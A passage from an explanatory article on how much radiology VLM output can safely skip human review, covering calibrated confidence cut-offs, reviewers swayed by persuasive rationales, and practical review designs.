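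The table shows the percentage of answers to SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, that each model could give without review at a 20% tolerance. The middle column is for the best of four existing confidence measures, with all of about 1,000 labels used to choose the cut-off. The last column is for a new measure trained on the model's internal vectors, using half of 1,000 labels for the training.

| Model | Correct | Accepted, cut-off only | Accepted, new measure |
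|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3 | 47.8 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4 | 54.6 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8 | 5.0 | 12.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5 | 0 | 0 |

At a 10% error tolerance, the largest share of answers the researchers could certify for any model was 26.9%, and at 5% they could certify none. A 5% error rate is the break-even point when a wrong answer does nineteen times as much harm as a right one does good. When the stakes are that high, a person would still have to review every answer from these models. Stronger models should do better, but a hospital would have to run the procedure again for each one.

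Skipping the upper limit works badly. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose a cut-off with an observed error rate of at most 20% in the labelled sample, the rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With the upper limit, this happened in 1 of 210 cases. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, without using any labels, led to an error rate above 20% in 12 of 28 cases.

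The guarantee covers an average, so the least confident answers that pass may be wrong much more than 20% of the time. It also no longer holds if the hospital changes its scanner or starts asking different questions. In this study, a language model supplied the labels, and the test questions were about the same images as the labelled questions.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict, from the wording of each question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. On SLAKE its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the best existing confidence measure and 0.84 for the newly trained one. This strengthens the doubt about ReXTrust, whose 12 questions repeat for every image. However, the wording alone was much less useful for finding a group of safe answers. With all five models combined, the classifier certified 13.3% of answers as safe, compared with 37.6% for the new measure.

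High confidence also did not show that a model had used the image. On another dataset, Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the image with unrelated photographs and identified the answers that did not change. Only one of the nine confidence measures gave those answers significantly lower scores, the one that asks the model whether its own answer is true. The unchanged answers were only about 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the others, so a large drop in confidence would have been wrong too. But a reviewer who wants to know whether the model used the image needs an image-removal test as well as a confidence score.

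### How reviewers respond to a persuasive mistake

Passing an answer to a person helps only if the person notices its errors. Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with suggestions from a model, and rated the quality of the written rationale for each suggestion (*Radiology*, August 2026, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*).

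When the model gave a better rationale, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises that to 42%. In one case, the model suggested synovial sarcoma for a mass that was a solitary fibrous tumour. Its rationale described the mass in convincing detail and scored four out of five, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, a good rationale for a rare fungal infection led all five readers to the right answer, including three who had first given a wrong one.

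The rationale may not be the only reason readers accept a wrong diagnosis. A diagnosis that is nearly right is easier to argue for and also harder to reject. To separate the two effects, a study would need to show different readers the same wrong suggestion, some with a strong rationale and others with a weak one.

Experts were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), but they still accepted some. Readers' confidence in their own judgement gave less protection (odds ratio 0.80). *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (May 2026) similarly found that human reviewers failed mainly by accepting too much, and that this was worst on the points that mattered most for safety.

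AuntMinnie also reports that descriptions written by radiologists raised accuracy from 27%, with GPT-4o looking at the images, to 76%, with GPT-5 reading the descriptions. Some of the difference comes from GPT-5 being the stronger model, but the comparison still suggests a sensible division of labour, in which a person says what the image shows and the model helps with what it might mean.

### Arranging the review

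If a reviewer catches a share q of the model's errors, the errors that remain are

$$(1-p)(1-q)$$

GPT-4o was wrong on 23.7% of the answers that passed the strict entropy filter. A reviewer who caught half of those errors would leave about 12% of the answers wrong. An organisation that assumes reviewers catch every error because a professional signs the document will badly underestimate its errors. It can measure the share they catch by planting known mistakes among the answers that go to review.

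A lawyer can avoid much of the influence of a model's fluent explanation by typing the rent and the notice period from the scan before seeing the model's version. Software then compares the two and flags any difference to be checked against the scan. This takes little time for a handful of important fields, and it works even when the model is consistently wrong. For a longer clause, it would help to show the lawyer an enlarged crop of the original next to the summary and hide the model's reasons until the lawyer has read the original.

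For an analyst, software can check the arithmetic, which leaves the units, columns and explanations to compare with the page.

A radiologist has no such arithmetic for checking the model's answer. Recording a diagnosis before seeing the model's suggestion shows where the two disagree, but it is not enough by itself, because some readers in the chest study changed their initial diagnosis after seeing the suggestion. That helped in the fungal infection case but could do harm in others. If radiologists had to cite a visible finding and its position on the image whenever they changed a diagnosis, they would have to look at the scan again instead of relying on the model's rationale.

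In all three professions, someone should also review a random sample of the answers that passed every filter. The entropy score and the confidence cut-off will not catch a false finding that the model repeats with full confidence. The sample also shows whether the error rate has changed since the organisation set its limits.

The person who takes over also has to stay good at the work. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found precancerous growths 22.4% of the time, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced, though other changes over the same period may have contributed to the drop. A department that uses AI drafts for most of its X-rays would be wise to have its radiologists read some unaided, including ordinary ones, and track how many findings they miss.
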